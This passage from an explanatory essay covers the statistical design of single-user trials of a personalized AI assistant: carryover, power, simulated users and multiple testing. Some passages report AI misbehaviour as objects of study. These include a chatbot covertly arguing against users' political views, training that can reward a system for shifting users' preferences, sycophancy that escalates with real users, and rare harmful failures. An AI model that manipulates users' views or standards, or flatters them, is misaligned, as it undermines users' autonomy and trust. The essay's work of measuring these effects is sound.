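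Washout is the traditional remedy in medicine. For an assistant, it would mean a day without the assistant before each day of the trial. In the first example, with b<sub>C</sub> at 4, the trial would then measure a difference of 6 points. The gaps stop the generic version from benefiting from the personalized one, but they also stop one personalized day from building on another, so the trial misses four points that she would get in permanent use. The trial would also take twice as long, and she would do half of her work without help. Chatters and colleagues note that withdrawing a treatment can harm a patient. They suggest switching directly from one treatment to the other and measuring only after the old effect has gone and the new one is steady.

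With seven-day phases, this means discarding the first rating after each switch. The remaining six days in each phase give the full difference of 10 points. The length of the phases is a bigger problem than the lost ratings, because twenty working days have room for fewer than three phases, so a good or bad week could easily decide the result.

Online platforms face the same trade-off in switchback experiments. A ride-hailing company cannot test new fares on half of a city's drivers, because those drivers compete with the rest. Instead, it switches the whole city back and forth between the old and new fares, treating the city as a single subject. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, give the example of a dispatch system that keeps drivers well spread out. When the company switches to a simpler system, the drivers are still well placed, so the simpler system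 looks abnormally good, just as the generic assistant does when the project manager reuses Monday's report structure.

Hu and Wager calculated how carryover that fades exponentially affects an experiment's error. Without carryover, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the experiment's length, so halving the error takes four times as long. With carryover, an ordinary switchback can do no better than 1/∛*T*, so halving the error takes eight times as long. Discarding the observations just after each switch brings the rate almost back to 1/√*T*. These results assume that carryover fades, so they don't apply to effects that persist or accumulate, such as a skill the user never loses.

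Bojinov and colleagues worked out how often to switch conditions. Switching too often leaves few stretches long enough for the old effect to fade, while switching too rarely gives few independent comparisons. Under fairly weak assumptions, the best plan is to toss a fair coin to choose the condition about once per carryover length, with a double-length stretch at each end. If the effect of a fare change lasts two hours, the company should toss about every two hours.

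If carryover lasts one day, the project manager's colleague would toss a coin on day 1 and on each of days 3 to 19 of a twenty-day trial, and repeat the previous day's version on days 2 and 20. The analysis uses only days that follow a day on the same version. This leaves about half of her ratings, but she can use them to estimate the 10 points she wants to know about. She also has to know how long carryover lasts. Bojinov and colleagues propose running a series of experiments to find out, which is much easier for a company than for one person.

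She can also include the lag in the analysis, as in the method of Liang and Recht described earlier. With an independent coin toss each day, she can estimate b<sub>A</sub> and b<sub>C</sub> separately and add them to get 10. If the daily errors are independent, the sum has twice the variance of the estimate of b<sub>A</sub> alone, so she needs about twice as many days for the same precision. This keeps every rating but depends on the model. If the effect of a personalized day lasts a week, a model with a one-day lag will miss part of it.

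*Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) describes how the combined effect of present and past treatment approaches the effect of permanent use as exposure gets longer. Carryover can cause larger errors if the effect does not grow steadily, as with an assistant that delights its user for a week and then starts to annoy her.

When the effect cannot be undone, the developer can use the multiple baseline design described earlier, which never switches back. The developer could turn personalization on for the project manager's reports in the second week, for her emails in the third and for meeting preparation in the fourth, and then leave it on. She would rate each kind of task separately. The design fails if what she learns from the reports also improves her emails before personalization is turned on for them. It also needs software that can personalize one kind of task at a time. Three tasks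 can be assigned to three start dates in only six ways, so a randomization test could not give a p-value below 1/6. Drawing each start date at random from ten possible days would give 1,000 combinations.

### When the assistant changes what the user wants

All these remedies assume that a score of 70 means the same thing at the end of the trial as at the beginning, but an assistant can change the standard its user applies.

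In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned each participant to one. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points, as people with the warm versions tired of them and people with the cold versions grew to like them.

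Attachment, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and rose faster with the warm versions. People who had used those versions also scored about 6 points higher on desire for future AI companionship. Among people who talked to the chatbot only once, its warmth had no significant effect on this desire a month later. The month of warm conversation did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

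The experiment shows that people's wishes can shift within the length of an ordinary trial. It does not show that a personalized assistant will change its user in this way, because it varied warmth, and personalization through memory had mostly null effects. The experiment also supports asking the project manager how well the assistant helped rather than how much she liked it, because ratings of helpfulness did not differ overall between the warm and cold versions, and that comparison stayed stable through the month.

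Suppose she at first wants an assistant that points out flaws in her plans. By that standard, she gives the generic version 65 and a more agreeable personalized version 60. After three months with the personalized version, she has come to want encouragement, and she gives the generic version 60 and the personalized version 72. A trial at the start would favour the generic version, and a trial at the end would favour the personalized one. Each trial would correctly measure how well the versions fit what she wanted at the time, so better randomization would not remove the disagreement.

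*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) asks which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. It argues that common training methods, which treat preferences as fixed, can reward a system for influencing those preferences. A developer who compared versions only by users' ratings after months of use would run a similar risk, because the top-rated version might be the one that had most changed its users' standards.

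Sometimes a user's standard changes for the better. She may discover that blunt criticism improves her reports and come to want more of it. A measure that does not depend on her standard, such as the blinded count of errors, can help distinguish this case from one where she has merely grown used to praise. It will not work in every case, because many changes in taste do not affect the number of errors.

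She can at least find out whether her standard has moved. Before the trial, she judges twenty pairs of saved answers, one from each version, and afterwards she judges the same pairs again. If her choices are as unreliable as those in the memory experiment, six or seven will change even if her standard has not, so she needs to look at the direction of the changes. If seven change and six of those move towards the personalized version, a lean at least that strong in its favour would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time. She cannot learn from this test what moved her standard, since she used both versions. If her old and new standards favour the same version, she need not choose between the two standards. If they favour different versions, she should report both results, because statistics cannot settle which of her preferences ought to count.

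In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how fast ordinary chatbot use changes people's minds. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against one group's views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved the group's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation.

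The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. Even after the researchers adjusted for exposure, the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was only 0.068. There was no clear sign that the effect built up from week to week. A later analysis found a larger effect, 0.099, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, which would fit an influence that soon fades. But people's own behaviour determined who was in this group, so the comparison is weak evidence.

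A side experiment suggests that more direct influence lasts longer. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either the benefits of social media or a balanced view. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A three-week washout between periods would therefore have removed less than half of the effect, and few users would accept one that long.

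These results make it less likely that an assistant will greatly change a user's political opinions without her noticing during a trial of a few weeks. They are less reassuring about whether it will change her standard for judging the assistant, because universal basic income rarely came up, whereas an agreeable assistant can be agreeable in every conversation. She also can't count on noticing the assistant's influence. People in the covert group rated their chatbot as more biased, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues could detect differences of that size among about two thousand people, but one person's ratings would vary too much from day to day to reveal them.

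### Model updates and the life of a result

The assistant may also change during the trial for reasons unrelated to the user, and how much error this causes depends on the design. Suppose the developer replaces the underlying model halfway through, and the new model raises ratings of both versions by five points. In the project manager's paired trial, the gain cancels out in every pair except one that straddles the update, and that pair can shift the average difference across the ten pairs by only half a point. If she had used the generic version for ten days and then the personalized one for ten, the full five-point gain could have looked like a benefit of personalization.

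Pairing does not protect against an update that changes the value of personalization. Her four-point average could come from a benefit of eight points before the update and none after it, in which case it would be wrong for both versions of the assistant.

She should ask the developer to keep the same model throughout and to record which one it was. If the developer will not, her colleague can send both versions the same few requests every morning, save the answers, and look for a sudden change in length or style. Either precaution can fail, since the developer may soon retire the model it kept for her, and an update can affect her work without showing in the answers to a few test requests.

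A longer trial is more precise but also more exposed to such changes. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) describes this conflict for switchbacks, which need time to collect data but assume that the marketplace stays much the same during that time. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists rapid change, large carryover and high switching costs as conditions that may make the design unsuitable, and a personalized assistant can have all three.

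Even if no update interrupts a trial, its result applies only to similar conditions. As Hu and Wager point out, a result from December may not hold in July. If the project manager ran her trial while preparing annual reports, she has learned little about a quarter full of negotiations. Her result also starts to go out of date as soon as the developer unfreezes the memory.

Some effects take longer to appear than any trial of this kind can last. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. A twenty-day trial could not have detected such an effect. However, the study cannot establish that the companionship caused the decline, because participants chose whether to use the service and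 almost two-thirds did not return for the second survey.

The project manager should therefore treat a result as out of date when the model changes, when the memory has grown a good deal, or when her work or her standard has shifted. Between full trials, she can run a small check. Once a month, on dates she does not know, her colleague switches her to the generic version for two days in a row and counts only the second day. If carryover lasts one day, comparing those second days with personalized days that follow other personalized days estimates the effect of permanent use. A single generic day would not be enough because, in the first example, it would still carry four points from the day before, and the estimate would be 6 instead of 10.

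## Power: how many comparisons one user must make

Before a trial starts, the project manager needs to know how long it must run. The power of a trial is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power and accept a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect when there is none.

Few medical trials on one person reach that standard. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* (Tang and Landes, 2020) cites one review that found a median of 20 measurements per patient and another that found a median of three treatment cycles. *Efficacy of ultra-micronized palmitoylethanolamide (um-PEA) in geriatric patients with chronic pain*, a trial protocol, has only two pairs of periods per patient and acknowledges that a practical number of pairs rarely gives 80 to 90 per cent power.

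### Side-by-side choices

The simplest case is a user who sees two unlabelled answers to the same request, in random positions, and picks one. If she has no preference overall, she will pick the personalized version about half the time. Over *n* choices, her observed share varies around 50 per cent with a standard error (its typical chance deviation) of 0.5/√*n*. A two-sided 5 per cent test counts the result as significant if the share is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent. To pass that line 80 per cent of the time, her true share *p* must lie about 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Solving for *n* gives

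n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| How often she truly prefers the personalized version | Comparisons if every answer is reliable | Comparisons if one answer in five is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 134 |
| 60% | 194 | 543 |
| 55% | 783 | about 2,180 |

The number of comparisons a user needs is roughly 2 divided by the square of the difference between her preference rate and one half. Halving that difference therefore quadruples the number of comparisons. At ten comparisons a day, a user with a 60 per cent preference needs about four working weeks, and a user with a 55 per cent preference needs almost sixteen.

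The calculation assumes that each choice is independent and has the same chance of favouring the personalized version. Ten choices between drafts of the same report are not independent. The calculation also assumes that she always picks one answer. In the memory experiment described earlier, people called roughly one pair in six a tie. If she does the same and discards the ties, she needs about 233 comparisons to get 194 usable ones.

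A much shorter trial is likely to miss a real preference. With 20 comparisons, she must choose the personalized version at least 15 times for a significant result. If her true preference is 60 per cent, the chance of that is only 13 per cent. Any significant result would also exaggerate her preference, because it would put it at 75 per cent or more. A non-significant result would be weak evidence about whether the versions differ.

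PRISM-X, the experiment with 530 returning participants, suggests how strong real preferences are. From the participants' rankings, Kirk and colleagues estimated that the individual model beats the base model 59 per cent of the time and the pooled model 51 per cent of the time. A user with exactly those preferences would need about 240 choices to detect her preference over the base model and about 19,600 to detect her preference over the pooled model. The 19,600 figure is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the 51 per cent runs from 49 to 53. Even at 53 per cent, she would need more than 2,000 choices.

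### The cost of unreliable answers

The last column of the table uses the earlier estimate that one answer in five departs from the user's settled preference. That estimate comes from the 68 per cent test-retest agreement in the memory experiment and assumes that slips are independent. At this error rate, a true preference of 60 per cent appears as 56 per cent, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 194 to 543.

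There is a shortcut for any level of agreement. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, her lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, so the number of comparisons grows by about 1/(1 − 2*e*)². Test-retest agreement *a* is (1 − *e*)² + *e*², so (1 − 2*e*)² equals 2*a* − 1. She can therefore multiply the number of comparisons by

1 / (2a − 1)

Agreement of 90 per cent multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1.25, 68 per cent by 2.8, and 60 per cent by 5. At 50 per cent, no number of comparisons is enough.

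The multiplier is uncertain. The 68 per cent comes from 75 repeated pairs, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 57 to 79 per cent, so the multiplier could be as high as 7 or as low as 1.7. A user who repeats only twenty pairs of her own will estimate her consistency even less precisely, though she can find out whether her answers are close to random.

The adjustment is also easy to apply twice by mistake. It is meant for a preference the user assumes she would show if she never slipped. If she picks the personalized version in 60 per cent of a first batch of real comparisons, that figure already reflects her slips, so she should plan for 194 comparisons, not 543.

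### Ratings and the size of the effect

For ratings, the corresponding formula is

n = (2.8 × SD / effect)²

Here *n* is the number of pairs, SD is the standard deviation of the differences between the two ratings in a pair, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The project manager's differences had a mean of 4 and an SD of 4.1, so the formula gives about eight pairs for an effect of that size. Allowing for the uncertainty of estimating the SD from so few pairs raises the number to eleven. To detect a gain of two points, she would need about 33 pairs, or 66 working days.

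The ratings invented for her vary unusually little. In PRISM-X, the individual model beat the pooled one by 1.46 points. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 20, a single user needs about 1,470 pairs of conversations to detect a margin that small.

The real spread may well be larger. The appendices to PRISM-X report that ratings had a standard deviation of 21.8 after adjustment for the model, the topic, technical errors and each participant's general tendency to rate high or low. If the two ratings in a pair vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 31, and the requirement rises to about 3,500 pairs. That number may be too high for one person. Two conversations that begin with the same request on the same day probably have something in common, which would make the difference between their ratings vary less. The figure of 31 also includes real disagreements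 between participants about which model is better, which add no noise to a trial on one user.

| Standard deviation of paired differences | Pairs to detect 8 points | Pairs to detect 4 points | Pairs to detect 1.46 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 49 | about 370 |
| 20 | 49 | 196 | about 1,470 |
| 31 | 118 | 471 | about 3,500 |

PRISM-X had about 2,115 trials in which a participant compared the models. Kirk and colleagues report a standard error of 0.68 points for the margin, so an experiment of that size has only about a 58 per cent chance of detecting a true margin of 1.46 points. With four trials each, a participant's own estimate of the margin had a standard error of roughly 15 points, which is far too large to detect such a margin reliably.

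A trial on one user may still be feasible, because her effect may be far larger than the average. If personalization gave a fifth of users 7.3 points and the rest nothing, the average would still be 1.46. A user who gained 7.3 points would need about 140 pairs if the standard deviation were 31, or about 59 if it were 20. Nobody knows how widely the effect varied among participants in PRISM-X, because the published analysis allows for differences in how high they rate overall but not in how much they gain from each model.

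A user should therefore plan her trial around the smallest gain that would change her decision. Suppose the project manager would share her conversations with the developer for a gain of four points but not for two. She can run a trial with enough power to detect a gain of four points and accept that it will probably miss a smaller one.

She also has to decide how much time to spend on the experiment. *Evaluating Personalized (N-of-1) Trials in Rare Diseases* concludes that, from the patient's point of view, experimentation should take up no more than a third of the study, leaving the rest for using and checking the result. If the project manager expects the current model to last six months, the same proportion would allow her about 40 working days, or 20 pairs. She could then detect a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, which is 2.6 points if her ratings vary as little as in the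 example, but 12.5 points if their standard deviation is 20.

### Measurements that resemble each other

The formulas above treat every comparison as new information. With autocorrelation, though, ten successive ratings contain less information than ten independent ones. In the simplest case, the correlation is *r* between neighbouring measurements, *r*² between measurements two steps apart, and so on. A long series of *n* measurements then determines the person's average about as well as

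n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, the fraction is 0.43, so 100 daily ratings count as 43. With 0.7, they count as 18.

How much this harms a trial depends on the schedule. Suppose the project manager's daily ratings have a correlation of 0.4, and she uses the generic version for ten days and then the personalized one for ten. Each ten-day average is worth fewer than five independent days. If she instead uses each version once in every pair of days, in random order, the correlation helps her, because a bad week lowers both ratings in a pair and cancels out of their difference. The variance of her estimate would be less than a third of what it would be with two ten-day phases. Carryover may still force her to use longer phases, which would make the trial longer.

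Random pairs do not remove correlation in the benefit itself. If personalization helps more with reports than with negotiations, and she spends two weeks on reports and then two on negotiations, successive differences will resemble each other. Tang and Landes calculated the smallest effect that a trial of twelve pairs can detect with 80 per cent power in a one-sided 5 per cent test. It is 0.77 standard deviations if successive differences are uncorrelated, 1.25 if their correlation is 0.4, and 1.86 if it is 0.6. They also warn against relying on their tests with very few observations, partly because the correlation is hard to estimate.

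*Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* describes enlarging a trial on one person by measuring more often within each period or by adding periods. For a user of an assistant, extra ratings on the same day soon add little. If two ratings from the same day have a correlation of 0.5, five of them are worth only 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent ratings. A user who has made five ratings on Monday therefore learns more from one rating on Tuesday than from a sixth on Monday.

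### Different questions, different sample sizes

*Sample size considerations for n-of-1 trials* (Senn, 2019) gives formulas for five planning criteria, because the same set of trials can serve several purposes. A presentation by Senn lists five questions an analysis might address, and Senn's article for a statistics company gives the variances needed to answer most of them. The table combines these questions and variances. Here *n* is the number of people, *k* is the number of pairs of periods per person, 2σ² is the variance of one paired difference, and ψ² is the variance of the true effect between people.

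| Question | Variance of the answer | Standard error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one treatment better? | 2σ²/(nk) | 0.6 |
| What was the average effect in the people studied? | 2σ²/(nk) | 0.6 |
| What would the average effect be in future people? | (ψ² + 2σ²/k)/n | 0.8 |
| What was the effect in one person in the trial? | 2σ²/k, from that person's data alone | 6.3 |
| What will the effect be in a person outside the trial? | ψ², plus the variance in the row for future people | 5.1 |

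The example has 100 users with ten pairs each, paired differences with a standard deviation of 20, and true effects that vary between users with a standard deviation of 5. A developer who wants the average effect gets it to within a point or so. A user who analyses only her own ten pairs has a standard error of 6.3 points. She would in fact do slightly better to ignore her own data and assume that she is average. Her own data become the better guide only when *k* exceeds 2σ²/ψ², which is 16 pairs in this example. (She can also combine the two sources, which improves on both.)

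Yang, Steingrimsson and Schmid (2021), in *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials*, extend Senn's formulas. They allow several measurements in each period, a free choice of schedule, and correlation between one person's measurements. For a two-sided 5 per cent test, their formula for power is very nearly

power = Φ(Δ/SE − 1.96)

Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, SE is the standard error of the estimate, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For one person's effect, SE is the square root of the treatment entry in the matrix (XᵀΣ⁻¹X)⁻¹, where X records which treatment the person had at each measurement and Σ holds the variances and correlations of the measurements. The formula assumes no carryover, no trend and known variances.

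One of their worked designs has 32 people, each with four periods and six measurements per period. The difference worth detecting is 1, and the true effect varies between people with a variance of 1. The measurements have a variance of 4, and neighbouring measurements have a correlation of 0.4. The formula gives about 98 per cent power to detect the average effect. For one person analysed alone, the standard error is about 1, as large as the difference worth detecting, and the power is about 17 per cent.

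The schedule makes a large difference here too. If each person's 24 measurements came from 24 short periods in random pairs, the individual standard error would fall to about 0.6 and power would rise to about 38 per cent. Yang and colleagues likewise found that, for a fixed number of measurements, estimates from one person's data were more precise with more periods.

Researchers have used their calculator to plan real trials. The protocol *Combined N-of-1 trials to assess open-label placebo treatment for antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* calls for 112 measurements from each patient and assumes a correlation of 0.7. With 18 patients, the trial would have 93 per cent power to detect an average difference of 0.8 points on an 11-point scale. By the simple formula above, the 112 measurements would estimate one patient's average about as precisely as 20 independent ones.

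### Rare failures

All these calculations concern averages. A user may also want to know whether her assistant ever does something seriously harmful, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person or encouraging her to stop taking a medicine. Such failures may be too rare to affect her average rating.

Suppose a user has 100 conversations with the personalized version and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were 3 per cent, the probability of seeing no failure in 100 conversations would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, she can rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent, but not lower ones. In general, after *n* conversations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

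| Conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Only conversations with the personalized version count, so a trial that splits 100 conversations equally between two versions leaves a limit of 6 per cent on the failure rate. At five conversations a day, she would need 600 working days with the personalized version to lower the limit to one in a thousand. Even that rate would be alarming if a single failure could get her fired.

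The limit also assumes that she recognizes every failure. If she notices only half of them, 100 conversations in which she noticed no failures are compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent. The limit applies only to conversations like those in the trial, so a trial consisting of conversations about quarterly reports would not show whether the assistant responds badly to a user in crisis.

Comparing two failure rates takes more data than setting a limit on one. To have 80 per cent power to detect that personalization has doubled the rate from 1 to 2 per cent, she would need about 2,300 conversations with each version. A short trial on one user therefore can't show that an assistant is safe. The developer has to look for rare failures across many users, and with tests designed to create the dangerous situations.

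### Can simulated users supply the missing data?

A language model can produce thousands of judgments in the time it takes a person to make one. If it could imitate a particular user well enough, the number of comparisons that user could make would no longer matter much. Kirk and colleagues tested this kind of imitation by repeating PRISM-X with simulated participants. They asked GPT-4o to play each person, given that person's demographic details, self-description and written preferences for AI behaviour.

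They used two main methods. In the first, the simulator read the real participant's four conversations and then ranked the models. In the second, it received only the topic, held its own conversations with all four models, and then ranked them. The researchers compared the simulated rankings with the real ones in 1,855 matched trials.

| | Simulator reads the real conversations | Simulator holds its own | Person's ranking compared with own ratings |
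|---|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement (1 is identical, 0 is chance) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Same favourite out of four | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

For the group as a whole, the simulations' estimates of the four models' strengths correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 for the first method and 0.98 for the second. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four models, especially when one is clearly the worst. The simulator that read the real conversations also rated the pooled model slightly higher than the individual one, reversing the human result on the comparison that matters most for personalization.

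The simulations predicted individual people's rankings poorly. Rank agreement of 0.22 means that the simulator ordered two models the same way as the person about 61 per cent of the time, and 0.11 means about 56 per cent. People's own rankings and ratings agreed on about 78 per cent of pairs. They made both judgments in the same sitting, though, and might agree with themselves less after a few days.

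Some of their errors were systematic. The simulator that held its own conversations ranked the first model on its list best in 44.9 per cent of trials and the last in 7.2 per cent, although the order was random. People ranked the first model best in 24.1 per cent of trials and the last in 28.6 per cent. Random ordering stops this bias from favouring one version, but it adds a lot of noise.

The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. Simulated users drifted towards familiar policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. On a ten-point scale of flattery and agreement, simulated users averaged 3.41 and real users 1.18. When a real user became more flattering, the model's next reply tended to be more flattering too, but when a simulated user did, the next reply tended to be less flattering.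 A developer who tested for sycophancy with these simulators would miss how it escalates with real people. Giving the simulator the person's real opening request did not make its rankings noticeably more accurate.

Low accuracy would not matter much if the simulator's errors were independent. If it matched a user's choices 61 per cent of the time, her 60 per cent preference would appear as about 52 per cent, which a developer could detect with about 4,000 inexpensive simulated judgments. But a simulator with an inaccurate model of her tastes will make the same mistake each time. Collecting more judgments then gives a more precise estimate of how often the simulator chooses each option, which may not reflect her preference.

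Kirk and colleagues stress that they tested a simple, widely used method and that more advanced simulators exist. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one may imitate people better. Simulation is already useful for discarding versions that nearly everyone dislikes, and for checking that a planned analysis works before a real user spends weeks on a trial. To use a simulator in place of a particular user, a developer would first have to show that it predicts her choices. It would take 194 of her choices to tell a simulator that is right 60 per cent of the time from one that guesses, the same number needed to detect a 60 per cent preference without a simulator.

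## Multiplicity: false findings from many tests, looks and users

When personalization makes no difference, a test at the 5 per cent level will still give a significant result one time in twenty. The project manager can accept that risk for a single test, but the chance of at least one false finding grows if she tests ten outcomes, tries five versions of the assistant and checks the results every evening, while a thousand other users do the same. Some of those tests will be significant by luck, and people tend to notice and report the significant ones. Statisticians call this problem multiplicity.

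### Many outcomes

If personalization affects none of ten independent outcomes and each is tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. The chance is usually somewhat lower for a single user because the outcomes are related. For example, a day with fewer errors tends to get a higher rating.

The simplest remedy is to name one primary outcome before the trial, as the project manager did. If she had treated five outcomes as equally important, she would have needed a correction. In the table, the p-value of 0.021 for the daily rating comes from her ten pairs, and the others are invented.

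| Outcome | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent editing | 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| Errors in reports | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Daily rating | 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Endorsement after a week | 0.037 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |
| Tasks abandoned | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.05 |

Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/5, then the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first two outcomes pass and the daily rating fails, so she has two findings. The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold and accepts that outcome and every one above it in the table, which gives her four findings.

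Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5 per cent, however the outcomes are related. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, at or below 5 per cent if the tests are independent or positively related. Holm's method therefore suits a user who would act on any single finding, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a developer who is screening many results and will check the promising ones again.

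Her daily rating would have counted as a finding if she had named it in advance, even though its p-value would have been the same. The correction accounts for her having run five tests, any of which could have come out significant by chance. It can also change the conclusion of a real experiment. In PRISM-X, the difference in first choices between the individual and pooled models had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.054 after Kirk and colleagues applied a false discovery rate correction.

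Corrections also require longer trials. Holm's first threshold for five outcomes is 0.01, and a two-sided randomization test needs at least eight pairs to give a p-value that low.

Outcomes that can only count against the personalized version need no correction for multiple testing. If she requires both higher ratings and no rise in errors, the second requirement makes a false claim of benefit less likely. It also makes a false alarm about harm more likely, but she would lose only some time rereading transcripts.

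### Many versions

Suppose a developer offers the project manager five personalized versions that differ in tone and in how much they use her history, and she compares each with the generic version in ten pairs of conversations. If none is better, the chance that at least one passes a one-sided 5 per cent test is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23 per cent.

If she picks the version with the highest average, she will also tend to overestimate its advantage. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 20, each average has a standard error of 6.3 points. The largest of five independent errors is, on average, 1.16 standard errors above zero, so the winner will seem about 7.4 points better than the generic version even if all five are only as good as it is. With ten versions, the winner will seem about 9.7 points better.

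Each version's average is its true effect plus luck, so picking the highest average favours versions that had good luck, even when one version really is the best. If one version adds four points and the other four versions add nothing, the best version has the highest average only about 38 per cent of the time. When it does, its average is about nine points, although its true effect is four.

The remedy is a fresh trial. She uses the first results only to choose a version, then compares it with the generic one on new conversations and estimates its effect from the new data alone. This is a single test, so it needs no correction. A Holm correction of the first five tests would also have controlled false findings, but it would not have reduced the inflated estimate. The fresh trial can show only that her choice beats the generic version. *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for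 Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats whether one version is better than all the others as a separate question with its own test.

Researchers sometimes split the data from a finished experiment, using one half to make a choice and the other to evaluate it. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, show that the result can depend heavily on the split. They tested whether giving each person the treatment predicted to suit them beats giving everyone the best single treatment. In data from a trial of depression treatments, where earlier analyses had found no such benefit, 8 per cent of random half-and-half splits showed a statistically significant one. A researcher who tried a few dozen splits could probably have found a significant result to report.

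Li and Brunskill's own test averages over many splits. In each round, a person's data help either to choose the treatments or to evaluate them, but never both. The test found no significant benefit in the depression data, but it did find one in job-training data to which they had added a real benefit. Tests using a single split missed that benefit 11 per cent of the time. A user who runs a fresh trial avoids the problem, because they choose the treatment using earlier data and evaluate it using data from the new trial.

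### Looking before the end

A user who can see her running results will be tempted to stop early, as the patient in the asthma trial did, or to add another week when the result is nearly significant. If the versions are equal and she runs an ordinary 5 per cent test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19 per cent. With twenty tests it is about 25 per cent. The chance with ten looks is lower than the 40 per cent for ten independent outcomes because successive tests share most of their data, but it keeps rising with each further look.

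Anytime-valid inference lets her check the results as often as she likes. Suppose she makes side-by-side choices and keeps a running score that starts at 1. She multiplies the score by 1.2 each time she chooses the personalized version and by 0.8 each time she chooses the generic one. If the score ever reaches 20, she stops and concludes that she prefers the personalized version.

To see why this controls error, suppose she has no preference, so each choice is equally likely to go either way whatever happened before. The average multiplier is then (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1, so the expected score stays at 1 however long she continues. Let *q* be the probability that the score reaches 20 before a final date. If she stops when it reaches 20, or on the final date if it never does, the cases that reach 20 contribute at least 20*q* to the expected score and the others contribute at least zero. Since the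 total is 1, *q* is at most 1/20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however late the final date is.

Her eight wins and two losses in ten pairs give a score of 1.2<sup>8</sup> × 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 2.75, far short of 20. Even without a loss, she would need 17 wins to reach 20. The score ignores the size of each win, and it requires stronger evidence early on because she was free to stop at any time. If she runs a second trial, she can start it at 2.75. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains that such products remain valid even when the data determine when to stop.

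If she truly prefers the personalized version in 60 per cent of comparisons, she will reach 20 after about 150 comparisons on average. The number varies widely, though, and she must plan for about 220 to have an 80 per cent chance of success. A one-sided test with a fixed length would need about 153 for the same chance. Being able to check the results as she goes therefore lengthens the trial she has to plan for, although half the time she will finish within about 120 comparisons.

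The multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 suit a 60 per cent preference. With a 55 per cent preference, the score would tend not to grow under those multipliers, so 1.1 and 0.9 would be better. She can change the multipliers during the trial, as long as each pair averages 1 and she sets it before seeing the next result.

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a method for testing whether AI models understand financial charts, adds two precautions. It runs a second score with the multipliers reversed, to detect an effect in either direction. Using two scores doubles the error rate, so the project manager would stop at a score of 40 instead of 20. It also updates the score once for each independent episode, not once for each related comparison. Ten choices between drafts of the same report should likewise change her score only once.

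Malenica, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials*, developed a version for numerical outcomes. They want participants to see interim results because people who record data for weeks without feedback may lose interest. They simulated 1,000 trials with no treatment effect, each with up to 30 blocks of ten measurements. When they ran an ordinary t-test after every block, about 60 per cent of the trials had produced a false finding by the sixth block. Six looks at independent data would produce false findings in only about 16 per cent of trials, so something else probably contributed, perhaps that the test treated related measurements as independent. The O'Brien-Fleming method, which medical trials use for a few planned looks, did better but still produced false findings in more than 5 per cent of trials.

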